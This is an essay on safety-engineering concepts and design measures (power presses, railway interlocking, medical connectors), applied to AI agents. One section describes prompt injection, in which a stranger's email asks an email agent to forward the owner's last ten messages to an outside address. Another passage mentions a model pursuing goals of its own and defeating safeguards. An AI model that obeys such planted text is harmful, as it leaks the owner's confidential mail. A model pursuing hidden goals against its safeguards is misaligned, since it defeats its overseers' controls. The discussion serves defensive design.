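# Does the possibility of unsafe use make a system unsafe? A systems-engineering standard and its meaning for AI agents

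## What engineers mean by loss, hazard and risk

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, vehicles, industrial plants and software from injuring people or destroying what they value. Some engineers hold that a system is unsafe if people can use it unsafely, even if they rarely do. On this view, if a worker loses a finger through a moment's carelessness, the machine has a defect that the designer should have removed.

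Other engineers dispute the claim, chiefly because hardly any useful object would satisfy it. A kitchen knife, for example, can cut the cook. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Systems Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, describes absolute safety as unattainable and recommends aiming for a very low probability of harm. According to the article, a safe system should also tolerate simple, foreseeable mistakes by its operators. The disagreement is therefore partly about which mistakes a safe system must tolerate, and partly about the word "safe", which standards define in several ways. AI agents are language models that can send messages, run commands and change files. The same dispute arises over them because anyone who gives a program such powers has to decide whether instructions to use them carefully are enough.

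### A press that can close on a hand

A mechanical power press stamps or cuts metal between two dies. *Injuries and Amputations Resulting from Work with Mechanical Power Presses* (1987), a bulletin from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, describes how it works. A motor keeps a flywheel spinning. When the operator starts a stroke, a clutch connects the flywheel to a crankshaft, which drives a ram down towards a fixed bed. The upper die is attached to the ram and the lower die to the bed, and the metal between them takes their shape. On many presses the operator inserts and removes each piece by hand, so a hand passes between the dies repeatedly during a shift.

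A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of finding hazards, lets those people decide what to list as losses. The list may include death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission or leaked information. At the press, the most important loss is a crushed or severed hand, and the employer might also list a broken die.

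A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here it is the ram closing while a hand can get between the dies. The hazard exists even if the ram closes all day without hurting anyone because nobody reaches in. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind keeps it away from people. They also warn analysts not to confuse a hazard with its causes. A worn brake or a distracted operator is a possible cause, and an analyst who lists only causes may inspect the brake and overlook the pedal. Some states that sound dangerous are not hazards, because the system has to enter them to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but it has to fly, just as a press has to close.

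Risk combines the severity of a loss with its probability. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for developers of software with machine-learned parts, multiplies the two and adds that rough grades such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazard to tackle first. Severity at the press is easy to establish. NIOSH reports that the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), counted 2,908 injuries on mechanical power presses between 1975 and 1983, and that 49% of them resulted in an amputation.

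Probability is harder to estimate. NIOSH put the number of amputations among power press operators at 1,600 to 2,000 a year and the number of mechanical press operators at 151,000, which works out to 11 to 13 amputations a year for every 1,000 operators. Workers' compensation records from 29 states, cited in the same bulletin, show rates several times lower, at 1.91 cases per 1,000 for young male operators and 1.58 for everyone else. The first count includes amputations on other kinds of power press, which may explain part of the difference.

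Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, drops probability from the definition of risk and instead measures risk by how well a system's controls can keep its behaviour within safe limits. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international statement of general safety principles, uses the older definition, which combines severity and probability.

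### A sign, a course and two buttons

Suppose the employer wants fewer crushed hands. The cheapest measure is a sign on the press that warns operators to keep their hands clear. The hazard remains, because the ram still closes on a space that a hand can enter. The sign makes a loss less likely only if people read it, believe it and act on it at the right moment.

Training also leaves the hazard in place, though it can change more of what people do. It can teach operators of a foot-controlled press not to "ride" the pedal by resting a foot on it between strokes, a habit that NIOSH lists as hazardous. Training seems less able to prevent some other errors. In a simulation, the NIOSH researchers Trump and Etherton found that accidental pedal presses became much more frequent once the pace of work passed 17.5 strokes a minute. They concluded that people doing repetitive tasks gradually lose control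 of their feet beyond such a rate. The threshold applies to the tasks they simulated and would differ for other jobs.

A two-hand control acts on the hazard itself. The press has two palm buttons set apart, and the clutch engages only when the operator presses both, so both hands are away from the dies when the ram starts down. eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the current US regulation, requires that the ram stop if the operator takes a hand off either button, that each operator at a shared press have a separate pair of buttons, and that only a supervisor or safety engineer be able to move the buttons.

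The position of the buttons matters because an operator can press both, let go and reach in before the ram has stopped. NIOSH calls this after-reach. The regulation therefore sets a minimum distance D between the buttons and the dies:

D = 63 inches per second × T

Here T is the time the press takes to stop, and 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second is the assumed speed of a human hand. If the ram needs a quarter of a second to stop, the buttons must be more than 40 centimetres from the dies. NIOSH researchers then measured the hand speeds of 60 press operators at a simulator. Of these operators, 28% moved faster than the constant, as did 79% of the men under 31. The fastest hand reached 3.6 metres per second, enough to cover 90 centimetres in a quarter of a second. NIOSH concluded that a constant high enough for everyone would put the buttons too far from the dies to be of much practical use.

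Operators also bypass the buttons. Some tie one down so they can run the press with one hand, which is why the US rules require a circuit that makes the operator push both buttons again for every stroke. The buttons also don't protect a passer-by who leans in, whose hands aren't on them. Of the 2,908 injuries in OSHA's figures, 1,801 happened on foot-controlled presses and 876 on hand-activated ones. We can't compare the risks without knowing how many presses of each kind were running, but people were still getting hurt at presses with hand controls.

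For a time, American regulation was stricter and required presses that could work without anyone putting a hand between the dies. OSHA (1975), answering a safety consultant's letter, confirmed that a standard of December 1974 had revoked this "no hands in dies" requirement. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace regulator, explains that the rule was revoked because it had not made presses free of hazard, backup guards had not improved safety much, and the requirement's technical and economic feasibility was in doubt. OSHA turned to improving the use of a single safeguard and kept the old rule as a goal for industry.

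### Use error and the system boundary

A use error is an act or omission by a user that leads to a different result from the one the user wanted. The term does not imply blame. For example, a press operator might reach in to straighten a crooked piece after the ram has started down, or lose balance and step on the pedal. Tying down a button to make the press run faster is not a use error, because the operator gets the result they wanted. Lawyers and standards writers use a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for conduct that a supplier did not intend but could have predicted.

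Whether such conduct belongs to the press or to its surroundings depends on the system boundary, which defines the components, people and procedures that count as part of the system being judged. Leveson and Thomas treat a system as an abstraction chosen by the analyst, and they advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. At a nuclear power station, this would include the release of radioactive material but exclude the wind and possibly the location of the nearest city. The ILO Encyclopaedia recommends analysing worker and machine together, from transport and assembly through to maintenance and dismantling.

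The choice affects which remedies an engineer considers. An engineer who looks only at the press will treat the pace of work as someone else's responsibility, while one who looks at the whole workshop will find that a manager sets the pace and can lower it. Responsibility for prevention also depends on the remedy. Suppose a machine breaks and hurts someone after repeated use under abnormal conditions. The ILO Encyclopaedia observes that replacing it with a sturdier one places the onus of prevention on the machine, whereas ordering people to use it only under normal conditions places the onus on them.

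### Safety, reliability and security

Ladkin quotes Leveson's 1995 definition of reliability as the probability that equipment will perform its intended function for a set time and under stated conditions. The same passage defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses. Reliable equipment can therefore be unsafe. For example, a foot-controlled press in perfect order lowers its ram every time the pedal is pressed, even when someone's hand is under it.

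A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes several faults in a two-button starting circuit. One broken wire prevents the machine from starting, which makes it less reliable but endangers no one. A short circuit elsewhere starts the machine by accident. A jammed contact has no immediate effect, but from then on one button is enough to start the machine. Some malfunctions are dangerous in themselves, and OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010) covers one of them, in which a press runs an unintended stroke.

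Leveson argues that losses in which every part works as its designers intended are growing in number and importance, largely because computers now control so much. One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, an automatic protection system shut, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust-gas system, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

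Security concerns intentional harm. Zhao borrows a distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, who say that safety is about what a system may do to its surroundings, while security is about what threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both. In English the two words differ enough that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a new emphasis on national security and criminal misuse.

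Deliberate and accidental harm often involve the same parts of a system. A saboteur who joins two wires in the press's starting circuit causes the same short circuit, and the same injury, as worn insulation. Leveson's method therefore does not distinguish intentional from unintentional causes when an analyst lists the ways a loss could happen. The distinction does matter for estimating probability, because a saboteur, unlike ordinary wear, looks for the weakest point in the circuit.

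### An agent that reads email

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as running commands or sending messages. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds requests in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then continues. For example, if an owner asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, the agent opens each message, drafts a reply and sends it. Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an essay by a systems researcher, points out that when an agent sends an email, edits a database or starts a card payment, it changes something in the world in a way that may be impossible to undo.

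One possible loss here is that a confidential contract reaches a stranger's inbox. The hazard is a state in which the agent can read private messages and send text to any address without the owner's approval. If the owner writes "send the contract to Sam" and the address book lists two Sams, the contract may go to the wrong one, which is a use error. As in the workshop, the hazards we find depend on where we draw the system boundary. According to *Safety*, neither software nor a machine-learned model can be unsafe by itself, because harm arises only through its effects on the world or on people who act on its results. Someone who examines the language model alone will therefore find no hazard of this kind until they include the mailbox and the sending tool in the system.

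Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send the owner an ordinary enquiry with a line at the end asking the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The owner's request and the stranger's line both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. If it acts on the stranger's line, it forwards the messages even though no component has failed and the owner has made no mistake. *Safety* describes a related attack on image recognition, in which small stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. The email agent's designers cannot control what strangers write, just as a nuclear engineer cannot control the wind, but they can control which messages the agent can open and where it can send them.

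## Four readings of the claim that possible unsafe use means unsafe

A cook can slip while slicing an onion with a kitchen knife, pry open a tin with it, or stab someone. Anyone who holds that possible unsafe use makes a system unsafe has to decide which of these possibilities make the knife unsafe. People who argue about the claim often seem to decide this differently without stating their choice, so it helps to specify in the claim which uses count.

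### The claim as a formula

Let U be the set of uses under consideration and E the set of environments in which the system might operate. A use is anything a person does with the system, sensible or not. Let L(u, e) equal 1 if use u in environment e leads to a loss, and 0 if it does not. Under the possibility standard, a system is unsafe if

L(u, e) = 1 for at least one u in U and at least one e in E.

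The formula includes environments because a hazard causes a loss only in bad surroundings. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) assumes worst-case surroundings, so a designer who follows her can't count on a dry floor or good light.

The probabilistic standard needs the same sets and some numbers. Let P(u, e) be the probability that someone puts the system to use u in environment e during a fixed period, such as a year, and let p be the highest total we are willing to tolerate. A system is unsafe if

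Σ P(u, e) × L(u, e) > p,

where the sum runs over every combination of use and environment. If several harmful uses can happen in the same year, the sum overstates the probability of a loss, though only slightly when the probabilities are small.

The period has to be specified because small probabilities accumulate over repeated use. Suppose a press has a one-in-a-million chance of crushing a hand on each stroke and makes 1.25 million strokes a year. The probability of at least one crushed hand in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,250,000, or about 71%. The ILO Encyclopaedia defines a system's level of safety by the probability of unwanted occurrences "over a given period of time".

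The two standards treat improvements differently. Suppose an engineer finds three ways for an operator to lose a hand in a press, with yearly probabilities of 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.02%. If the limit is 0.5%, the press fails, because the total is 0.52%. Fixing the most likely problem lowers the total to 0.12%, and the press passes. Under the possibility standard, the press fails until the engineer has fixed all three problems.

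If p is zero, the sum exceeds it whenever at least one harmful combination has a positive probability. The two standards therefore give the same result, provided that every combination in the sets has a positive probability. Many engineers weight each probability by the severity of the loss, but this makes no difference when p is zero, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive severity is still positive.

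The proviso can fail, because an analyst may enter zero for a use that nobody has ever reported. The press then passes the probabilistic test even though an operator could use it that way tomorrow. Zero probability also doesn't mean impossible. The position of a hand varies continuously, so each exact position has probability zero, yet the hand is always in one of them.

A bigger difference in practice is that the possibility standard can be applied even when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design*, an article on the ethics of engineering, that designers often can't, especially when they have to predict how people will behave. He cites evidence that some drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. He thinks no one can assign a meaningful probability to such reactions while a design is new and untested.

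### Which uses count

The widest choice of U includes everything a person could physically do with an object, such as throwing it at someone.

A narrower reading includes every use the interface permits. The interface is the set of controls, openings and commands through which people act on the system. It permits a use if people can use the system that way without first breaking or altering something.

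U can also contain every reasonably foreseeable use, meaning the intended uses plus the mistakes and misuses a supplier could predict. At its narrowest, U contains only the intended uses.

A system that fails on its intended use also fails on foreseeable use and on physically possible use, because each broader category includes the narrower ones. Uses that the interface permits don't fit neatly into this order. Press operators foreseeably tie down a palm button, but this is tampering, not a use the interface permits. A keyboard, on the other hand, permits millions of commands that no designer would think of.

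Hansson uses the example of a bridge to show how much depends on the choice. Everyone holds the engineers responsible if the bridge collapses under ordinary traffic. But people also climb its arches, dive from it, throw things at passing boats, commit crimes in its dark corners and jump from it to kill themselves. Bridge builders have not traditionally had to answer for most of this. In favor of widening their responsibility, Hansson notes that a designer can often solve problems that later users can hardly solve. But he also points out that nobody can predict every future use, and he asks how a designer could be responsible for events she cannot foresee.

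We can test the four readings on a knife, a car, a hard disk and a very limited computer program. The last two examples come from Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on building systems with AI in them. The program, which he takes from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, labels a picture "hot dog" or "not hot dog" and does nothing else.

| Uses that count | Kitchen knife | Car | Hard disk | Hot dog classifier |
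|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Unsafe: someone can stab with it | Unsafe: a driver can aim it at a crowd | Unsafe: someone can drop it on a foot | Unsafe: someone can wire its answers to a dangerous machine |
| Permitted by the interface | Unsafe: the blade cuts whatever it meets | Unsafe: the driver can steer into a wall at speed | Unsafe if it holds the only copy of vital data, because it accepts a command to overwrite them | Safe, if nothing else acts on its answers |
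| Reasonably foreseeable | Unsafe: cooks slip | Unsafe: drivers speed and look at their phones | Unsafe if it holds the only copy, because people neglect backups | Safe, unless we expect someone to rely on it to avoid an allergen |
| Intended | Depends on whether a slip is part of the use | Unsafe: a careful driver can still meet ice or a reckless driver | Unsafe if it holds the only copy, because disks wear out | Safe |

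If we count every physically possible use, all four fail, and so does nearly everything else, since even a cushion can smother someone. A verdict this broad can't help an engineer choose between designs, because a press with a bare foot pedal and a press with a two-hand control would both be unsafe.

A reading that counts only what the interface permits separates the classifier from the others. Snover argues that it would not matter how intelligent the model inside the program was, or what it was "thinking", because the surrounding system allows it only two answers. This argument depends on the restriction holding. In an online discussion of whether AI models can be called safe, one participant gave the example of a car's entertainment system, which nobody would expect could drive the car off a cliff. Another replied that engineers fail to isolate the entertainment system from the car's controls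 more often than one would hope. Someone who calls the classifier safe therefore has to check what else its computer can reach.

The foreseeable-use reading matches everyday judgements better, since it lets us blame the maker of a press for a predictable slip and excuse the maker of a cushion. It also brings back some probability, because a supplier who leaves a use off the list as too far-fetched has roughly estimated its likelihood. But foreseeability isn't the same as probability. A bridge engineer can foresee a suicide that may happen once in decades, and a common error in a new product may surprise everyone. The list of foreseeable uses can also change with the design, as in the example of drivers with better brakes.

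The car fails even if we count only its intended use, because the formula includes environments that contain ice and other drivers. Whether the knife passes depends on how its use is described. If the use is "slicing an onion", the knife fails, because a wet board or a hurried cook can lead to a cut finger. If it is "slicing an onion with the fingers clear of the blade", cut fingers are excluded and the knife passes. A manufacturer could make almost any product count as safe by including careful behaviour in the description of its use. An unguarded press would pass if the manufacturer wrote in the manual that operators must keep their hands out. The ILO Encyclopaedia warns against this, noting that a system may be very safe within a narrow operating range and much less safe if its users can't keep within that range.

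### What the definitions of safety require

Some definitions of safety look like the possibility standard. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm, such as death, injury or damage to equipment. Because of the word "can", a press with an exposed ram is unsafe by this definition even if no operator has ever reached in. But the same standard grades risks by severity and probability, so it evidently allows for systems that are not free of such conditions.

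Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses. Taken literally, this covers only what happens, not what could happen, so the exposed press would be safe as long as its operators avoided accidents by luck. She can hardly mean this, because she describes safety engineering as preventing accidents by eliminating or controlling hazards. The word "controlling" allows hazards to remain in the design. Her 2011 book also included likelihood in its definitions of hazard level and risk level. She introduces the book's definitions by saying that people have argued about these terms for decades and probably won't all accept hers.

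Other definitions allow some risk. William Lowrance, in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), calls a thing safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. He himself explains safety as avoiding intolerable harm under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. His definition covers a fairly wide set of uses and sets the limit on harm above zero. These are separate decisions, and someone can be strict about one and lenient about the other. The claim that possible unsafe use means unsafe sets the limit at zero but doesn't specify which uses count.

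Defining safety by acceptability also has a weakness, because people accept risks for their benefits. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child takes a risk that most of us would find acceptable, but no one would call the house safe. Acceptability also varies with the person judging. *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* (2017), a conference paper on functional safety standards, points out that people's subjectivity and misconceptions may affect these judgements.

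*Safety Is More than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), by the philosophers Möller, Hansson and Peterson, distinguishes an absolute concept of safety from a relative one. Something is safe in the absolute sense only if it poses no risk, and in the relative sense if its risk has been reduced to a low enough level. A person who says "nothing is safe" usually means the absolute sense, while a mechanic who says "your brakes are safe now" means the relative one. The possibility standard with the widest set of uses is an absolute concept, which is why the knife, the car and even the classifier fail it.

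A yes-or-no standard of safety is easy to confuse with a requirement of zero risk. *Safety is our Top Priority?*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial plants, describes one conception of safety as a state that one either has or lacks. A limit on the probability of harm also gives a yes-or-no answer, although it tolerates some risk, so a regulator can require a clear pass or fail without requiring zero risk.

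Ordinary English counts somewhat against a purely all-or-nothing concept of safety. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that people often use "safe" in comparative forms such as "safer", and takes this as evidence that the term isn't absolute. The evidence isn't decisive, because absolute terms can have comparative forms too. People say that one cinema is emptier than another, although a completely empty cinema has nobody in it. Still, anyone who adopts the possibility standard needs another way to say that a press with a guard is better than one without.

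A better argument for requiring more than a low probability is that the estimate may be wrong. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, rejects the definition of safety as the inverse of risk because it leaves out gaps in our knowledge. He argues that every evaluation of a risk is an estimate, so a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible, and he proposes one based on shared judgement of the available evidence. His thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, concludes that an adequate concept must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

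Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis puts the probability of its sinking extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. This partly supports the possibility standard, since a very low calculated probability is not enough to rule out the need for further precautions. But Hansson's demand for another barrier against a loss is much weaker than a demand for a ship that cannot sink.

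### Whether a component can be unsafe

After attending an MIT workshop on STAMP, Leveson's accident model, Snover wrote an essay arguing that AI models should not be called "safe" or "unsafe" at all, because only systems can be safe or unsafe and a model is a component. In his view, calling a component safe is a category error, like saying that the number seven is heavier than the number four.

His main example is the hard disk. An engineer can know a disk's error rate and average time between failures and still not know whether it is safe. If a hospital keeps its only copy of the patient records on that disk, the system is unsafe. If the hospital stores the records on an array of redundant disks, copies them to data centres in different regions and checks them for errors every few hours, the same disk is part of a much safer system. But if the data centres are all in Miami, one hurricane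 can destroy every copy. Snover applies the same reasoning to AI. He is comfortable with a model that identifies hot dogs, but would regard the same model very differently if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room where no physician checked its advice.

The formula helps explain why judging a component on its own goes wrong. The component's environments then include every system anybody might build around it, and some of those systems are bound to be terrible, so every component would count as unsafe. In a related recommendation, Zhao distinguishes "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and advises engineers to make their arguments about the deployed system and its setting.

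Snover's conclusion seems too strong. A hard disk is itself a system, with a motor and software, and whether we call it a component depends on where we draw the system boundary. If its motor overheated and started fires, the disk would endanger people in almost any computer, and it would be reasonable to call the disk unsafe. The same could be true of an AI model. In the online discussion mentioned earlier, one participant agreed that there are only unsafe applications of models, but made an exception for "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", meaning the worry that a trained model might pursue goals of its own. If a model did that, its behaviour could defeat the safeguards of many systems, and an engineer would want to know about it before choosing those safeguards.

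Snover acknowledges that the comparison with disks also has a gap. Disks have measured failure rates and show warning signs before they fail, but for AI models engineers have only broad categories of concern, such as a tendency to make things up, and can't yet predict when a particular model is about to do so. He calls turning those concerns into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the field. Until someone solves it, an engineer who follows his advice has to design around flaws without knowing how often they will appear.

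### What a claim of safety has to rule out

The online discussion followed a post by Manheim, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. He starts with how engineers check a product. They specify what it must and must not do, then test whether it meets the specification, which only makes sense if it could fail. A metal rod, for example, may be rated to bear a certain load within a range of temperatures for a set length of time. Engineers can test all of these, and the rod may pass for one application and fail for another. Machine-learning models, and language models in particular, have no such specification. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has stated what people can safely use it for, verified that it meets a relevant standard, and told them not to use it for anything else.

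The rod example also suggests an answer to Snover. A rating is given to a component, but it describes how the component behaves in a stated range of systems. An engineer can use the rod's rating without assuming that the rod is safe in every bridge and engine.

Several commenters accepted Manheim's worry but disputed his conclusion. One imagined two identical cars with identical rods, only one of which has a safety standard. The commenter argued that the cars are equally safe, although it would be foolish to drive the one whose rod nobody had tested against any standard. Another pointed out that we can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe even though no standard exists for bears, and added that a simple web page doesn't become unsafe because its author failed to publish a list of approved uses.

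These replies distinguish between a system being safe and our knowing that it is, and Manheim largely conceded the distinction. He suggested that his title should have been about what people can claim. No one is entitled to claim that a system is safe in a specific way unless someone can describe how it might be unsafe in that way. This version is easier to defend. It also fits the hot dog classifier, which is safe because it can do so little and might otherwise look like a counterexample. We can describe how a program with only two possible answers could cause harm, for instance by triggering a machine, and then check that no machine is attached.

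Another commenter questioned whether a written standard was necessary even for that. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to get it to do dangerous things. The commenter took ARC's lack of success as evidence that such behaviour is hard to produce, even though no one had listed every dangerous thing in advance. People can recognise some kinds of harm when they see them. Manheim replied that the testers did have an idea, however informal, of what would be unsafe, and that he was criticising developers who had none. He said those developers were treating a product as safe because nobody had convinced them that it would hurt anyone.

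The commenters also disagreed about how much a standard can cover. One argued that builders mainly need to ensure that a house doesn't collapse, whereas a system that works with the whole of human language could cause every type of harm. Manheim answered that building safety also covers radon, air quality and the size of fire exits. He accepted that AI is harder but said this doesn't excuse having no account of the risks at all. Another participant observed that industries with standards still have accidents. Manheim noted that this shows standards are insufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary.

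For the possibility standard, the exchange means that U and L must be written down before anyone judges whether a system is safe. Saying only that a product "can be used unsafely" tells us very little, because even a cushion can be. An engineer should be specific enough for a colleague to test the claim, for example by saying that a clerk can erase the hospital's only copy of its records with a single command, which names both the use and the loss.

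### A definition or a design rule

We can read the claim as a definition of "unsafe" or as an instruction to designers. It works poorly as a definition. If "possible" includes every physically possible use, almost nothing is safe. If it includes only foreseeable uses, the definition is closer to what people mean when they criticise a machine, but it still makes every car on the road unsafe, regardless of seat belts or better brakes.

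The claim might be read as an instruction to designers that when they find a use that leads to a loss, they should change the design so that the use can't happen, rather than rely on people to avoid it. A designer can follow this without ever eliminating every unsafe use. The maker of a kitchen knife can round off the tip, which makes stabbing harder and slicing no worse, but has to keep the edge for the knife to cut. Dulling the edge may not make the knife safer either, since the ILO Encyclopaedia's chapter on hand tools warns that dull knives can be more hazardous than sharp ones. MIL-STD-882E contains a milder version of the instruction in its order of design measures, which ranks eliminating a hazard above warning people about it.

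OSHA's old rule against hands in dies had a similar role after it became only a goal. An employer could lawfully run a press that needed hand feeding, but engineers still had a reason to look for ways to feed the metal without hands.

An instruction of this kind needs a stopping point, which the claim itself does not supply. Someone has to decide when removing a dangerous use would cost too much or take away what the product is for. This is easy to decide for a knife's edge, because a knife needs it to cut. It is harder for a car's top speed, because a car that could not exceed the highest legal limit would still get its owner to work. A manufacturer that leaves higher speeds available has to explain what they are for, and can't defend them by saying that driving always involves some risk.

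## How engineers make unsafe use impossible

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), ranks the safety measures an engineer should try before relying on people to be careful. This ranking is known as the "design order of precedence". The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), has the same stated aim of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising risk where not.

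### Why warnings come last

The engineer's goal under the standard is always to eliminate the hazard. At a power press, that might mean dies that open by less than the thickness of a finger, with the metal sliding in through the gap. If this isn't feasible, the engineer looks for a design change that makes the accident less likely or less severe, such as a mechanism that ejects finished pieces so that operators reach in half as often. The next option is a device that interrupts the accident as it develops, like the two-hand control. If these measures don't do enough, the engineer turns to warning devices, such as a buzzer that sounds when a hand is near the dies, and finally to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

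AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, explains that procedures and training rank last because people make mistakes and trained people leave. Training also has to work on every stroke of the press. If an operator keeps both hands clear on 99.99% of strokes and the press makes 1.25 million strokes a year, a hand is between the dies 125 times a year.

The standard grades eliminating a hazard differently from every other improvement. A crushed hand that leaves someone with a permanent partial disability counts as "critical", the second-highest grade of severity. Probability has six levels. The second-lowest, "improbable", usually means less than one in a million, so the accident is still possible. The lowest, "eliminated", is reserved for hazards that no longer exist, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot achieve it. Lowering the probability of a critical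 accident from "remote" to "improbable" leaves the overall risk at "medium", while removing the hazard means there is no longer a risk to grade.

The standard therefore counts a hazard as "eliminated" only if an accident is impossible, and judges all other hazards by how probable an accident is. It also advises designers not to rely only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when an accident could be critical or catastrophic, but it doesn't prohibit this. Designers may reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a contractor with a tight budget could resort to a warning sign fairly quickly. An official with the right authority must then accept the remaining risk before people work with the equipment.

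### Keeping less of what can explode

In 1974, a broken pipe at a plant in Flixborough, England, released tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, looked beyond better pipes and asked why the plant needed to hold so much cyclohexane. He summed up his approach as "what you don't have, can't leak", and after Flixborough he became the best-known advocate of "inherently safer design".

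Engineers who follow Kletz try to use less of a dangerous substance or replace it with a safer one. If they can do neither, they may keep it in a milder state, such as cold or diluted, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes.

One of his examples is nitroglycerine. Manufacturers used to stir it in batches of about a tonne, while a worker watched the temperature from a one-legged stool that would tip him off if he fell asleep. The stool guarded against one use error but didn't reduce the amount of explosive. Later plants mixed the ingredients continuously in a vessel that held about a kilogram. This vessel could still explode, so it would also fail the possibility standard, but the explosion would be far smaller, and a strong wall might contain it.

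In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also favour designs without points of hazard, because such designs need fewer controls. They think AI research has neglected this approach.

Inherently safer design removes only the hazards that designers have thought to consider. Early refrigerators used toxic gases such as sulphur dioxide, and leaks poisoned people in their homes. From the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which are neither flammable nor very toxic. This was an excellent substitution by the tests engineers used at the time, but in the 1970s chemists found that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Designers can also move a hazard without noticing. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, and a designer who draws the system boundary at the factory gate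 will count this as an improvement even if the extra deliveries are more dangerous than the storage they replace.

### Locking railway levers together

A railway junction uses movable rails, called points, to direct trains. If a signaller clears the main-line signal while the points lead to the branch, a train may take the curve too fast or run into another train. Early signallers prevented this by pulling their levers in the right order. In the 1850s, engineers began to connect the levers so that pulling them in the wrong order was physically impossible, and in 1889 an Act of Parliament allowed the British government to require this on passenger lines.

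A junction might have one lever for the points, one for the main-line signal and one for the branch signal. Each lever has two positions, which gives eight combinations. The interlocking permits four of them. Both signals can be at stop with the points set either way, and each signal can be clear only when the points lead to its line.

In a mechanical frame, each lever moves a metal bar with notches in its edge, and small blocks slide between the bars. When the signaller pulls the lever for the main-line signal, its bar pushes a block into a notch in the bar for the points. This locks the points until the signaller puts the signal back to stop. If the points lead to the branch, the notch is out of line with the block, so the block can't slide into it and the signal lever won't move. A signaller who makes this mistake finds the lever stuck, and nothing changes on the track. Electronic interlockings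 apply the same kinds of condition in software.

The levers in a basic frame constrain each other, but the frame doesn't detect trains. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, a signaller forgot a local train standing on the main line outside his signal box, although he had just arrived on it himself. He cleared the signals for a troop train, which ran into the local train, and more than 200 people died. The interlocking allowed this because the signals and points were set consistently with each other. The signallers had not put the required collar on the lever to remind them that the line was occupied.

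Engineers already had a remedy in the track circuit, which passes a current through the rails and detects a train when its wheels short the circuit. It can hold a signal at stop for as long as a train is on the line, but Quintinshill had no track circuits. Even where track circuits are installed, the interlocking limits only what the signaller can do, so a driver can still pass a red signal unless the train has equipment that applies the brakes automatically.

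### Connectors that fit only the right line

Doctors inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into a vein. If they inject it into the fluid around the spine, it destroys nerve tissue and usually kills the patient. People with leukaemia often need a different drug injected into that fluid, so both syringes may be in the same ward on the same day. For decades both syringes fitted the same joint, the Luer connector. Manufacturers also used it on unrelated equipment such as blood-pressure cuffs.

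In January 2001 doctors at a Nottingham hospital injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an eighteen-year-old whose leukaemia was in remission, and he died about a month later. The hospital had procedures for keeping vincristine apart from drugs meant for the spine, but they failed that day. Deaths of this kind in several countries strengthened the case for a connector that would make the mistake physically difficult.

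ISO 80369, a series of international standards, specifies different connectors for different kinds of medical tubing so that one kind can't be attached to another. The part of the series covering spinal and epidural equipment appeared in 2016, while lines into veins kept the Luer shape. A doctor who picks up a Luer syringe of vincristine by mistake can't attach it to a spinal needle with the new connector, even if the doctor is exhausted and hasn't read the label.

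However, the connector's shape depends on the route, not the drug, so if a pharmacist fills a spinal syringe with vincristine, every joint still fits. Adapters between the two systems and leftover old needles also bring the danger back. Some hospitals therefore also supply vincristine in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe. A doctor who expects to inject a few millilitres into the spine is likely to stop and question a whole bag of fluid.

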